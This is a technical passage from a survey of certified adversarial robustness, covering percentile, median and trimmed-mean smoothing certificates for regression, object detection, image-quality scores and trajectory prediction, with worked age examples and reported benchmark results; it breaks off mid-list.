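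The second theory uses f-divergences, where f is unrelated to the function above. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their densities. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) uses these measures to build certificates that handle noise of any shape, and tests them on image and audio classification. The method first works out how large the divergence between the noisy versions of x and x' can get. It then uses convex optimisation to find the worst case among all distributions within that divergence of the original. The certificate is valid because this set includes every distribution the attacker can produce, but it is usually loose because the set also includes distributions the attacker can't produce.

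The choice of divergence determines how loose the certificate is. The hockey-stick divergences give exactly the smallest δ for each ε. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) restates the result of Dvijotham and colleagues that two well-chosen members of this family recover the best possible certificate for a classifier. The paper describes the original bounds from differential privacy as "sound but slack". In the age example, the slack came from the formula for the noise. With the exact δ, a single (ε, δ) pair and the zero at age 0, Lemma 2 gives the optimum of 38.

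The general form of the framework covers more than labels. It certifies that the average of a bounded quantity stays at or above zero for every allowed change. To prove that the mean age cannot exceed 40, we use 40 minus the age as the quantity.

### Using more than the mean

The bound of 38 is the best possible without information about how tightly the estimates cluster. Lemma 2 with the zero at 30 gave 33.3, or 31.8 with the exact curve, because it uses the averages of the positive and negative parts, which were 1.99 years each. The bound of 38 must also hold for a model that returns only 0 and 116, for which those averages would be about 22 years each.

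Using the full distribution closes the remaining gap. For any age t, "the estimate exceeds t" is a yes-or-no event, so the Gaussian formula limits its probability after the attack. Under the assumed normal distribution, that probability is at most what it would be if every estimate had risen by one year. Adding up the limits over all t, as in PixelDP's proof for averages, gives a mean of no more than 31, which the linear model attains. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, a 2020 paper on the confidence scores of classifiers, reports that its certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also improve when they use the distribution of the scores and not only the average. In the age example, Zhang and Frank's variance-based bound is nearly as tight, at 31.01, and doesn't use the range or the full distribution.

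### The range returns through sampling

So far every bound has used the true averages, which nobody knows. With 1,000 noisy runs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality places the true mean within

116 × √(ln(40)/2000)

of the sample mean, which is 5.0 years. If the sample mean is 30, the true mean may be as high as 35, and the formula for mean and range then certifies 43.4 instead of 38.0. The margin seems absurd for estimates that scatter by only 5 years, whose average over 1,000 runs typically misses the true mean by 0.16. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the scatter, though. It has to hold for every model with outputs between 0 and 116, including one that returns only the two extremes.

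Sampling error loosens the shifted bound more. Its positive part can reach 86 and its negative part 30, so their margins are 4.0 and 1.4 years, while each part averages only 1.99. With δ = 0.003 and the classical formula, the certified limit rises from 33.3 to 42.1, and most of its distance from 30 is now sampling error. Adding runs reduces the margin slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 1 year takes about 25,000 runs, and a tenth of a year takes 2.5 million.

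The empirical Bernstein bound, which Lecuyer and colleagues mention as an alternative, uses the observed scatter. A standard version gives the mean age a margin of about 1.7 years after 1,000 runs. The output range still accounts for 1.2 of those years, but that part shrinks inversely with the number of runs rather than with its square root. After 10,000 runs the margin is 0.27 years, compared with 1.6 for Hoeffding.

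Laplace noise removes the range from Lemma 2 but not from the sampling margins. Suppose the noise has the same standard deviation and the estimates the same distribution as before, and the attacker's change is 0.2σ in the 1-norm. Then ε is 0.28 and δ is 0, so Lemma 2 gives 39.8 with the zero at age 0 and 31.1 with the zero at 30, whatever the range. The Hoeffding margins still depend on the range and are as wide as before. Chebyshev's inequality would give a margin of 0.7 years after 1,000 runs without using the range, but it requires knowing that the standard deviation of the predictions is at most 5, and that limit could not come from the sample itself.

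### Truncation

Many predicted quantities, unlike ages, have no natural limit. For those, Lecuyer and colleagues suggest cutting the outputs off at a large value and choosing a small δ to match. Suppose the age model could return any positive number, though its estimates for this photograph cluster around 30. The designer would then have to choose the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Lemma 2, zero at 0, classical formula, best δ | Mean-and-range formula | Hoeffding margin, 1,000 runs |
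|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 55.3 | 38.0 | ±5 |
| 1,000 | 63.1 | 46.4 | ±43 |
| 10,000 | 70.9 | 54.2 | ±429 |

A wide cut-off brings back both penalties, which grow at very different rates. Each tenfold increase adds about 8 years to the bounds that assume a known mean. The best δ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the range, and ε rises only slowly as it does, so this half of the advice is sound. The Hoeffding margin, by contrast, grows in proportion to the range. With a cut-off of 1,000 and 1,000 runs, the mean-and-range formula certifies only that the mean stays below about 105.

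Limiting the output to a narrow range tightens both the certified bound and the sampling margin. If the model can return only ages from 20 to 40, the mean-and-range formula gives 31.6 and the sampling margin is 0.9 years. But the limits, unlike the zero, must be the same for every photograph, so the model would return 40 for a 70-year-old, and the certificate would be tight even though the prediction is 30 years too low.

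The certificate covers the truncated mean, which can be far from the original mean. If a model returns 30 in 99 runs out of 100 and 10,000 in the remaining one, its mean is 129.7, but truncating the outputs at 116 lowers the mean to 30.9. A proof that the truncated mean is stable does not show that the original mean is stable. The truncated mean is the better estimate of an age here, but for an insurance loss or a flood level, the rare large value may be the part that matters.

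Chiang and colleagues avoid the need for a cut-off by certifying the median instead of the mean.

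## Object detection: certifying the median instead of the mean

Chiang and colleagues turned to the median because they wanted to certify object detectors. A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label, such as "dog", and a confidence score. Each box is defined by four real-valued predictions, the horizontal and vertical positions of two opposite corners, measured in pixels. A useful certificate has to bound how far each coordinate can move, since a shift of two pixels does no harm but a shift of two hundred loses the object.

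The range-scaled bound on the mean is loose for box coordinates. Take an image 640 pixels wide and an attack of size 1.44σ, as in the main experiment of Chiang and colleagues. If the left edge of a box has a mean position of 320, the bound allows any mean between 48 and 592 after the attack, even if the detector places the edge within a few pixels of 320 in every noisy copy of the image. The bound is loosest for means in the middle of the range, so objects in the middle of the image get the weakest guarantees.

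### Percentiles under attack

Percentile smoothing runs the base model on many noisy copies of the input and returns a chosen percentile of the outputs. For p between 0 and 1, this is the value that a share p of the outputs falls at or below, and p = 1/2 gives the median. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and x' at a 2-norm distance of at most r from x, the certificate is:

the median at x' lies between the percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) at x

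The proof reduces the problem to a classifier with two labels. Let u be the upper of the two percentiles. An output is either at most u or not, so a function that returns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second is such a classifier. At x it returns 1 with probability at least Φ(r/σ). By the worst-case formula behind the tight radius for classifiers, a change of size r can lower a probability p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) but no further. Here that gives

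Φ(r/σ − r/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2

At least half of the outputs at x' are therefore at most u, so the median at x' cannot exceed u. Similarly, outputs below the lower percentile have probability at most Φ(−r/σ) at x, and hence at most 1/2 at x', so the median at x' cannot be below that percentile. If exactly half of the outputs lie on each side of a gap, any value in the gap is a median, and the paper's definitions specify which end to use. For a percentile p other than the median, the two limits are the percentiles Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± r/σ).

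In the age example, r = 0.2σ, so the limits are the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the noisy estimates. These are 29 and 31, so the median moves by at most one year.

The proof doesn't need an output range, because it depends only on how often outputs fall below a threshold, not on how far below they fall. It doesn't need δ either, because the classifier formula bounds the probability of that event directly. Rare extreme outputs, which ruined the bounds on the mean, have little effect on the median. For example, a model that returns a huge constant when its noisy input exceeds 10, and 0 otherwise, has a median of 0 whether the true input is 0 or 1.

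The median certificate depends on how tightly the outputs cluster around the median. If the noisy positions of the left edge are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the certificate limits the shift in the median to 7.2 pixels, whereas the range-scaled bound limits the shift in the mean to 272 pixels. Zhang and Frank's variance-based bound limits the shift in the mean to 13 pixels, but only if the designer can first establish a limit on the variance.

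### Exact confidence from sorted samples

Nobody knows the true percentiles at x, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them from n noisy runs. They sort the outputs into K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ and look for a position q at which K_q is almost certainly at least as large as the true upper percentile u. K_q falls short of u only if q or more of the outputs lie below u. Each output does so independently with probability at most p = Φ(r/σ), so the number of such outputs follows a binomial distribution, and

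P(K_q ≥ u) ≥ Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to q − 1

The designer takes the smallest q for which the sum reaches the desired confidence, and applies the same rule in reverse to find the lower limit. The sum printed in the paper runs from 1 to q, which selects a value one place too low. The calculation assumes only that the runs are independent. In the age example, using 1,000 runs at 95% confidence typically raises the upper limit from 31 to about 31.4, whereas Hoeffding's margin for the mean was 5 years.

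For detection, Chiang and colleagues use 2,000 runs and 99.999% confidence. At r = 1.44σ the true upper percentile is the 92.5th, so about 1,850 of the 2,000 outputs should lie below it, and they use roughly the 1,900th as the bound to allow for sampling error. The high confidence is necessary because each image needs many bounds. Twenty boxes, each with four coordinates and a label, need 200 bounds, an upper and a lower one for each value. If each bound fails with probability 0.00001, the chance that any fails is at most 0.2%.

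The number of runs also limits the radius. With 2,000 runs, the method cannot certify anything beyond about 2.5σ, because even the largest output is no longer certain enough to exceed the true percentile.

### From a list of boxes to a certificate

Percentiles need comparable numbers from every run, but a detector returns a list of varying length in no fixed order. If noise hides the first of three boxes, the second moves up to first place, and the "left edge of box 1" suddenly belongs to another object. Most of the engineering in "Detection as Regression" deals with this problem. The pipeline treats the detector as a black box and needs no retraining:

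1. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to the image, 2,000 times.
2. Remove most of the noise with a pretrained denoising network. The certificate remains valid because it covers whatever happens after the noise, and the detector sees images closer to those it was trained on.
3. Run the detector, including its usual step of discarding overlapping boxes.
4. Divide the boxes into bins by label and by the cell of a 3 × 3 grid that contains their centre. A dog that appears in only some runs then cannot disturb the positions of the cars.
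5. Sort the boxes in each bin by location, and fill the empty places with the value ∞.
6. Compute the median and the two limits separately for every coordinate, and for the label as a fifth coordinate. The label counts as certified only if its two limits coincide.

The fifth step would be impossible with a mean, because one infinite value would make the mean infinite. With percentiles, an infinite upper limit means that an attack might make the box disappear.

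The last step is to check whether the box still covers the object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each of the predicted box's four coordinates now has a lower and an upper limit, and Chiang and colleagues compute the overlap for all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of these limits and keep the smallest. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows from the derivatives that the overlap falls whenever a coordinate moves away from its true value, whatever the other three are. The worst value of each coordinate is therefore one of its two limits, so the 16 combinations are enough. If the limits let the left edge pass the right one, the worst overlap is zero.

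A box counts as certifiably correct if its worst overlap exceeds 0.5. Small objects are much harder to certify. If the median box matches the true one exactly and each side can move by up to 7.2 pixels, the worst overlap is 0.73 for an object 100 pixels square and 0.27 for one 30 pixels square. With the same shift, any square object less than about 49 pixels wide fails.

### Results on MS-COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 images from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, against changes of up to 0.36 in the 2-norm. That is enough to change a single colour value by 92 of its 255 levels. The main measure was average precision, which combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) over a range of confidence thresholds.

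The original detector, YOLOv3, had an average precision of 48.66% on clean images. Smoothing lowered this to 32.04%, and the certified average precision, a lower bound under any attack within the radius, was 4.18%. Much of this performance depended on how the boxes were sorted and binned. With boxes sorted by confidence score and no bins, the smoothed average precision was 17.60% and the certified value was 1.24%. Removing the denoiser from the best configuration had a larger effect, lowering the two values to 9.49% and 0.44%. Two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing but reached certified values of only 1.67% and 1.54%.

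Part of the drop to 4.18% comes from the denominator of certified precision. An attack can create false boxes as well as move real ones, so certified precision is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the largest number of boxes the detector could return under attack. That maximum grows quickly with the radius, based on results for the first 500 images at a high confidence threshold.

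| | Clean images, no certificate | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.36 | Radius 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89.3% | 63.1% | 41.4% | 28.9% | 15.8% |
| Recall | 16.1% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 9.1% | 6.8% |

At radius 0.36, more than half of the objects that the smoothed detector finds on clean images remain certified, but fewer than a third of the boxes it might return are certifiably correct.

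When Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector with a method called DAG, recall fell by only 1.1%, far less than the certificate allows. They conclude that the bound is probably quite loose. The attack may also have been weak, since it estimated the smoothed model's gradient from just five noisy samples.

### Two clusters, separate coordinates and 2,000 runs

The median is a poor choice when noisy outputs fall into two groups. Suppose 55% of the runs put an edge at 100 and 45% put it at 300. The median is 100, but an attack of only 0.2σ pushes the upper limit to the 58th percentile, which is 300. For some models the attack really does reduce the first group to 47% and move the median by 200 pixels, so the wide interval isn't an artefact of the proof. If the model can return only those two positions, the mean moves from 190 to at most 206, which makes it more stable than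 the median here, although no run puts the edge at either value.

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, give the example of a car that may either turn left at a junction at once or wait. They sort the noisy predictions into clusters, smooth within each one, and return one cluster's result at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. Their certificate gives a minimum probability that the answer lies in one of several small regions. In a simulated drone task with more than one route around the obstacles, the method cut collisions by 90% compared with smoothing all outputs together.

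Because each coordinate is certified separately, the 16 combinations include boxes that no single attack could produce. The attack that moves the left edge furthest may not be the one that moves the top edge furthest. The smoothed box can also combine edges from different predictions. If three equally common predictions span 10 to 60, 20 to 40 and 30 to 50 horizontally, the medians of the left and right edges give a box from 20 to 50, which none of the runs predicted.

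*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies the output as a whole. Its smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. The ball can use any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Let R be a radius around the answer at x that still captures more than half of the outputs after any allowed attack. For an attacked input x', the smallest ball also holds at least half of the outputs and has a radius of at most R, so the two balls must share a point and their centres are at most 2R apart. The method needs no output range and works for boxes, sets and whole images, but its guarantee is loose for single numbers. In the age example, 2R is 8 years, against one year for the median, and it stays above 6 years however small the attack. Finding the exact centre also often takes too much computation, and the general approximation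 raises the limit to 3R.

The 2,000 runs per image have proved hard to avoid. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) write that certified defences for object detection are still at an early stage and that so many runs rule out uses where detection must be fast. The main alternative, formal verification, analyses the network instead of sampling it, but they report that it does not yet work for large detectors. For classifiers, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certification step, typically 1,950 runs, with a single run of a low-compute test calibrated in advance. This guarantee is weaker because it limits how often the test wrongly approves inputs on average, but does not guarantee the result for any particular input.

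### Image-quality scores and noise in feature space

Percentile smoothing works equally well for outputs with a fixed range. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the share of a watermark's bits that a decoder recovers, which ranges from 0 to 1. The lower limit on that share rules out removing the watermark, and the upper limit rules out forging one.

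Image-quality models are harder to certify because the added noise lowers the quality they measure. These models predict the score that people would give a picture. Developers of image software use the scores to compare their products, so they have a reason to raise the score without improving the picture. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) combined median smoothing with a denoiser trained to preserve the ranking of images by quality. Across three datasets, the average certified interval covered 1.0% to 1.6% of the score range for changes up to 0.06, and 4.3% to 7.1% for changes up to 0.36. These intervals are narrow, but processing took about 300 times as long, and the smoothed scores agreed less well with human judgements.

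*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds noise to features inside the network instead of to the pixels. A large pretrained network processes the clean image once, and a small module condenses the result into 512 features. The method adds noise to these features 2,000 times, scores each noisy version with a small network, and takes the median score. The paper compares the methods by their rank correlation with human ratings on KonIQ-10k, a set of about 10,000 photographs, averaged over three quality models.

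| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Time without certificate | Time with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing of pixels | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 3.8 s | 4.2 s |
| The same with the 2024 denoiser | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.4 s | 7.9 s |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.033 s | 6.9 s |

Results in the same column do not reflect equal protection, because σ measures pixel noise in the first two rows and feature noise in the third. Adding noise to features is faster because the large network runs only once, but it provides no certificate. Plain and trimmed means of the pixel-noise outputs had the same correlations as the median, so for well-behaved scores the median's advantage is its certificate rather than its accuracy.

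FS-IQA's own certificate has a gap. The percentile argument proves that the score stays within its limits for any change of up to σ in the features. An attacker changes pixels, however, so the method must also show how far a pixel change can move the features. PixelDP uses a sensitivity that holds for all pairs of inputs. FS-IQA instead measures the sensitivity at the one image in question, as the largest singular value of the matrix of derivatives J, and reports the radius

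σ / ‖J‖

This formula treats the network as linear around the image. Suppose a feature equals the square of a single input, the input is 0.1 and σ is 0.1. The slope is 0.2, so the formula gives a radius of 0.5. But raising the input by 0.5 moves the feature from 0.01 to 0.36, which is three and a half times the change that the certificate covers. The method abstains when the derivatives are nearly zero, which happened for 1.5% of images, but a network can also have a moderate slope at the image and become steeper a short distance away. The limits on the score are therefore proved for changes to the features, but the radius in pixels is an estimate.

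## Angles, ages and trajectories: certifying that a prediction stays within a tolerance

The median certificate takes an attack size and returns an interval that the prediction cannot leave. Users of regression models often need the reverse. They know how far the prediction can acceptably move, such as 10 degrees for an angle or 5 metres for a position, and want to know the largest input change that keeps it within that tolerance.

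Setting any bound on the prediction's movement equal to the tolerance and solving for the attack size gives a certified radius. In the age example, the noisy estimates are roughly normal with mean 30 and standard deviation 5, so an attack of size r moves the median by at most 5r/σ years. A tolerance of 6 years therefore gives a certified radius of 1.2σ. No valid certificate can give a larger radius, because an attack of size 1.2σ can move the linear age model's prediction by exactly 6 years. For the same photograph, methods designed around a tolerance give radii from 0 to 1.2σ.

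### Counting acceptable outputs

*RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) lets the user choose an accepted interval for each output and a probability P. It defines a randomized model as robust at x if, for every allowed perturbed input x', each output lies in its interval with probability at least P. The probability is over the noise drawn at prediction time, so with P = 0.8 an output under attack may fall outside its interval up to one time in five.

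Their first theorem covers the base model run once on a noisy copy of the input. As in the proof for the median, "inside the interval" and "outside" serve as two labels, so the worst-case formula for classifiers applies. If a share p of the noisy outputs at x is acceptable, the share stays at or above P for every change up to the radius

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

With P = 1/2, this is the radius of a two-label classifier. The formula holds for unbounded outputs and for any error measure, since the user's choice of measure affects only p. To estimate p, the designer counts the acceptable outputs and computes an exact binomial lower confidence limit.

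In the age example, the interval from 24 to 36 contains 77% of the noisy estimates. No certificate is possible for P = 0.8, because fewer than 80% of the estimates are acceptable even without an attack. For P = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.74σ.

If a model has several outputs, its overall certified radius is the smallest of their radii, but the probability still applies to each output separately. If each of the three coordinates of a camera position stays in its interval with probability 80%, the probability that all three do may be only 40%.

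### An average of bounded outputs

A single noisy run is a poor prediction, so RS-Reg averages n runs. Because rare large outputs can move an average by any amount, the theorem for averages requires a known output range. Let f(x) be the base model's prediction on the original input, t the tolerance and b the top of the range. In the worst case considered, the acceptable outputs average f(x) and all the others equal b. The overall average then stays in the interval as long as the share of unacceptable outputs is at most

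t / (b − f(x))

The bottom of the range gives a similar limit, and the smaller of the two limits applies. The number of unacceptable outputs follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability that the average stays within the range.

For the age model this share is 6/86, or 7%, so about 93% of the noisy estimates must remain acceptable under attack. Only 77% are acceptable before the attack, so RS-Reg certifies nothing for the average. The average of many runs is far steadier than a single run, but the theorem doesn't reflect this because its bound covers the worst case, in which every unacceptable estimate is 116.

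The theorem also assumes that the acceptable outputs average close to f(x) and that n is large. If the acceptable outputs gathered at the edge of the interval, a few bad outputs would push the average outside it. Rekavandi and colleagues remove both assumptions with a "discounted certificate". It assumes that all acceptable outputs lie at the edge, so it guarantees only a wider interval for the average. With their discount factor of 2, accepting outputs within 5 metres guarantees an average within 15 metres.

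Rekavandi and colleagues tested the method on camera re-localisation, which means estimating a camera's position from a photograph. They used 120 views of Great Court in Cambridge and assumed an output range of 100 metres. Averaging lowered the position error but gave smaller certified radii than the base model, even though the discount had tripled the tolerance. They attribute the smaller radii to the wide output range. They also estimated p with only 75% confidence, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% for classifiers.

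### Trimming before averaging

Later in 2024, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, by Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, removed the need for an output range. Its smoothed model sorts the n outputs, discards a share α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the mean, and as α approaches 1/2 it becomes the median.

The proof is short. Let m be αn, rounded to a whole number. If at most m outputs fall outside the accepted interval, trimming removes all of them, wherever they lie. The remaining outputs are all inside, and so is their average. If more than m fall outside, the proof assumes the worst and counts the prediction as lost. So if each output is acceptable with probability q after the attack, the trimmed average is acceptable with probability at least

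Σ C(n, k) (1 − q)ᵏ qⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m

Suppose 90% of outputs are acceptable and n = 50. Without trimming, the bound is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, because a single bad output could make the average unacceptable. With trimming, the bound rises to 62% for α = 0.1, 94% for α = 0.15 and 99% for α = 0.2. A single noisy run is acceptable 90% of the time, so trimming improves on it only if α is somewhat larger than the share of bad outputs.

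For the radius, the designer finds the smallest q at which the sum reaches P and puts it in place of P in the formula for a single run. With many runs this q lies just above 1 − α for almost any P, so the radius approaches

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

This grows with α, so the certificate is always strongest for the median. But trimming less can improve accuracy, because averaging more outputs reduces random error when the outputs are well behaved.

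Even with α near 1/2, the radius in the age example is only 0.74σ, compared with 1.2σ from the percentile certificate for the median. The radius is smaller because the proof limits the total share of bad outputs to α, even though trimming removes a share α from each end. In the example, 23% of estimates fall outside the interval, half too high and half too low. Counting the two sides separately would give σΦ⁻¹(0.885), or 1.2σ, the same radius as the percentile certificate.

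Rekavandi and colleagues also convert the certificate to other p-norms with p above 2. For the ∞-norm, they divide the radius by the square root of the number of input values. That square root is 1,109 for their 480 × 854 colour photographs.

They repeated the camera test on three Cambridge scenes with α = 0.35, again at 75% confidence.

| Scene | Images | σ | Tolerance | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
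| Great Court | 760 | 0.05 | 5 m | 0.8 |
| King's College | 343 | 0.08 | 1 m | 0.8 |
| St. Mary Church | 530 | 0.1 | 5 m | 0.9 |

In every scene, the trimmed model had a lower certified median error than the base model. This measure adds a 1.5-metre penalty to each image whose radius is too small. In Great Court, the results were about as good as those of RS-Reg, without tripling the tolerance. Some images had negative radii, meaning that too few noisy outputs were acceptable even without an attack. Many of these images were badly lit, partly blocked or taken from an awkward angle. Each prediction used ten runs, so trimming 35% from each end would remove 3.5 outputs. If that is rounded up to four, following the paper's own 50-run example, only the two middle outputs remain, and their average is the ordinary median.

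### Where the interval is centred

Both methods center the accepted interval on the base model's prediction or the correct answer. Zhang and Frank object that users receive the smoothed model's prediction, which may differ. Suppose the age model returns 40 for the clean photograph while its noisy estimates still average 30. The interval from 34 to 46 then contains 21% of the noisy estimates, so neither method certifies anything, although the smoothed prediction is as stable as before.

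Simply moving the interval to the smoothed prediction would invalidate the proofs, because that prediction is random and depends on the runs used to estimate p. Using one batch of runs to locate the centre and a fresh batch to estimate p avoids this problem. The objection is right about the two methods as published, but it doesn't rule out counting acceptable outputs in general. It also doesn't affect the percentile certificate, whose limits surround the smoothed median.

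### A radius from the variance

Zhang and Frank certify the mean directly, using how much the noisy outputs scatter. Let X be a noisy copy of x, m the mean output and s the standard deviation of the outputs. Let ρ(X) be the density of X under noise centred at x', divided by its density under noise centred at x. Weighting each output by ρ turns an average at x into an average at x', so the attack shifts the mean by the average of f(X)(ρ(X) − 1). Because ρ − 1 averages zero, subtracting the constant m from f(X) changes nothing:

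shift = E[(f(X) − m)(ρ(X) − 1)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The first is s. For Gaussian noise and an attack of size r, the second is √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1). Hence

shift ≤ s√(e^(r²/σ²) − 1)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance t and solving for r gives the certified radius

σ√(ln(1 + t²/s²))

Zhang and Frank derive the same result using the calculus of variations, which also identifies the worst-case model. Its outputs differ from m in proportion to ρ − 1, so they rise exponentially in the direction of the attack. This model has the permitted variance, so no better bound follows from the variance alone.

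In the age example, an attack of 0.2σ can shift the prediction by at most about one year. A tolerance of 6 years gives a radius of 0.94σ.

### Adding the gradient and the range

The remaining gap to 1.2σ closes if the designer also knows how steeply the smoothed prediction changes at x. Let G be the length of its gradient. Split f(X) − m into a linear function of the noise, with the gradient as its slope, and a remainder uncorrelated with the noise. The linear part has variance σ²G², which leaves s² − σ²G² for the remainder. The same split of ρ − 1 gives a linear part with variance r²/σ². Multiplying the two linear parts contributes at most rG to the shift, when the attack points along the gradient, and Cauchy–Schwarz limits the contribution of the remainders:

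shift ≤ rG + √(s² − σ²G²) × √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²)

The bound increases with r, so a simple search finds the radius at which it reaches the tolerance. For the linear age model, G is 5/σ and the remainder is zero, so the bound is exact. If the smoothed prediction were flat at x, with the same scatter of 5 years, an attack of 0.2σ could move it by at most 0.14 years.

The method needs no access to the model's internals. The gradient equals the average of f(X)(X − x)/σ², so the designer can estimate its length from noisy runs. The bound doesn't use the gradient's direction, so there is no need to estimate the whole vector, which would take far too many runs.

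A known output range helps because the exponential worst case would eventually exceed it. Zhang and Frank therefore cut off the worst-case model at the limits of the range, which lowers the largest possible shift. The mean now matters too, because it determines how much room the outputs have on either side. The bound has no closed formula, but the worst case varies only along the gradient, so a computer can find it as a function of one variable. How much the range helps depends on how widely the outputs scatter. For the age model and an attack of 0.2σ, it adds practically nothing, because the worst-case model from the variance bound almost never leaves the range from 0 to 116. If the outputs scatter as widely as the range permits, the variance adds nothing, and the bound without the gradient is the mean-and-range formula.

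The radii for the age example, ignoring sampling error, are:

| Certificate | Radius for a tolerance of 6 years |
|---|---|
| RS-Reg, average of bounded outputs | none |
| Mean and range | 0.15σ |
| α-smoothing, α near 1/2 | 0.74σ |
| Variance | 0.94σ |
| Variance and gradient | 1.2σ |
| Percentiles, for the median | 1.2σ |

### Tests on rotated digits and faces

Zhang and Frank compared their certificates with α-smoothing on two tasks, using 100 test images for each. In the first, a network predicts how far a handwritten digit from MNIST has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. In the second, an existing model estimates age from face photographs in the UTKFace dataset, with a tolerance of 6 years. Each method used the noise level that gave it the largest mean radius.

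| Certificate | Mean radius, digits | Mean radius, faces |
|---|---|---|
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Mean, variance and range | 0.090 | 1.651 |
| Mean, variance, gradient and range | 0.210 | 2.152 |

On the digits, using the variance without the gradient did worse than α-smoothing. With the gradient, the method certified all 100 images and worked best at σ = 0.75, a noise level at which α-smoothing certified none. Its predictions remained accurate despite the heavy noise. At a radius of 0.15, 95% of images were both certified and within 10 degrees of the true angle, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. On the faces, α-smoothing returned a radius of zero for 59 of the 100 images. It beat the gradient method on 24 images, by 0.234 on average, while the gradient method did better on the other 76, by 1.830 on average.

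The large radii for faces should be checked against accuracy, because noise with σ = 0.75 on pixel values between 0 and 1 hides much of a 64 × 64 face, and a model that predicted nearly the same age for every face would also be very stable. The main comparisons also omit the percentile certificate for the median. It would have been a stronger baseline than α-smoothing because it avoids the centring problem and equals the gradient bound in the age example.

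The statistical guarantee is weaker than for the median or α-smoothing. Variances and gradients lack the exact binomial limits that counts have, so Zhang and Frank use confidence intervals that become correct only as the number of runs grows. They report that the approximation is very accurate with at least 10,000 runs, but the test on faces used 5,000.

Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5, trying to move its prediction by more than 10 degrees. For 18 of the 100 images, the attack failed at every distance up to 5. For the other 82, it needed on average 3.4 times the certified radius. In 2 cases, however, it succeeded inside the certified radius, once at only 39% of it. They attribute this to estimation error and note that 95% intervals allow for 5% of failures. The observed rate is within that limit, but the success at 39% shows that a wrong radius can be far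 too large.

### Predictions with several plausible answers

An average is misleading when the noisy outputs cluster around different answers. Estimates of 178° and −178° describe almost the same rotation, but their average is 0°. The problem is more serious in traffic, where averaging a predicted turn with a predicted wait gives a trajectory that no driver would follow.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests plain averaging on models that predict a vehicle's path from its recent movements. The attacker is the other driver, who deviates from the original path by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre, along a path a real car could follow. The defence averages predictions over 20 noisy versions of the observed path. Schumann and colleagues add the noise either to the recorded positions or to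 the underlying control inputs, such as acceleration. Noise on the controls keeps the altered path drivable, whereas noise on positions can produce impossible jumps.

They used two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two datasets, one of left turns in a driving simulator and one of real German roundabouts. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions for some of their settings, all with σ = 0.25 metres or its equivalent in the controls.

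| Model and dataset | Noise | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | none | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| | controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | none | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | positions | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| | controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ADAPT, left turns | none | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
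| | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Each model had one setting that helped against every attack on both datasets: noise on positions for Trajectron++ and noise on controls for ADAPT. The gain for Trajectron++ on left turns was very small, from 0.66 to 0.64 metres under the weakest attack. The wrong kind of noise can do more harm than the attack, as it did for ADAPT on roundabouts.

These results are empirical, and Schumann and colleagues leave certificates to future work. The last row suggests why certificates would be useful. The measured error falls from 1.51 to 1.43 when the attacker's limit rises from 0.25 metres to 1 metre. The true worst-case error cannot fall, because an attacker who may deviate by 1 metre can also make any deviation of 0.25 metres, so the stronger attack probably missed the worst case.

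Clustered smoothing, from August 2026, addresses both the averaging of incompatible answers and the lack of a guarantee. Figueiredo and colleagues build the certificate in five steps:

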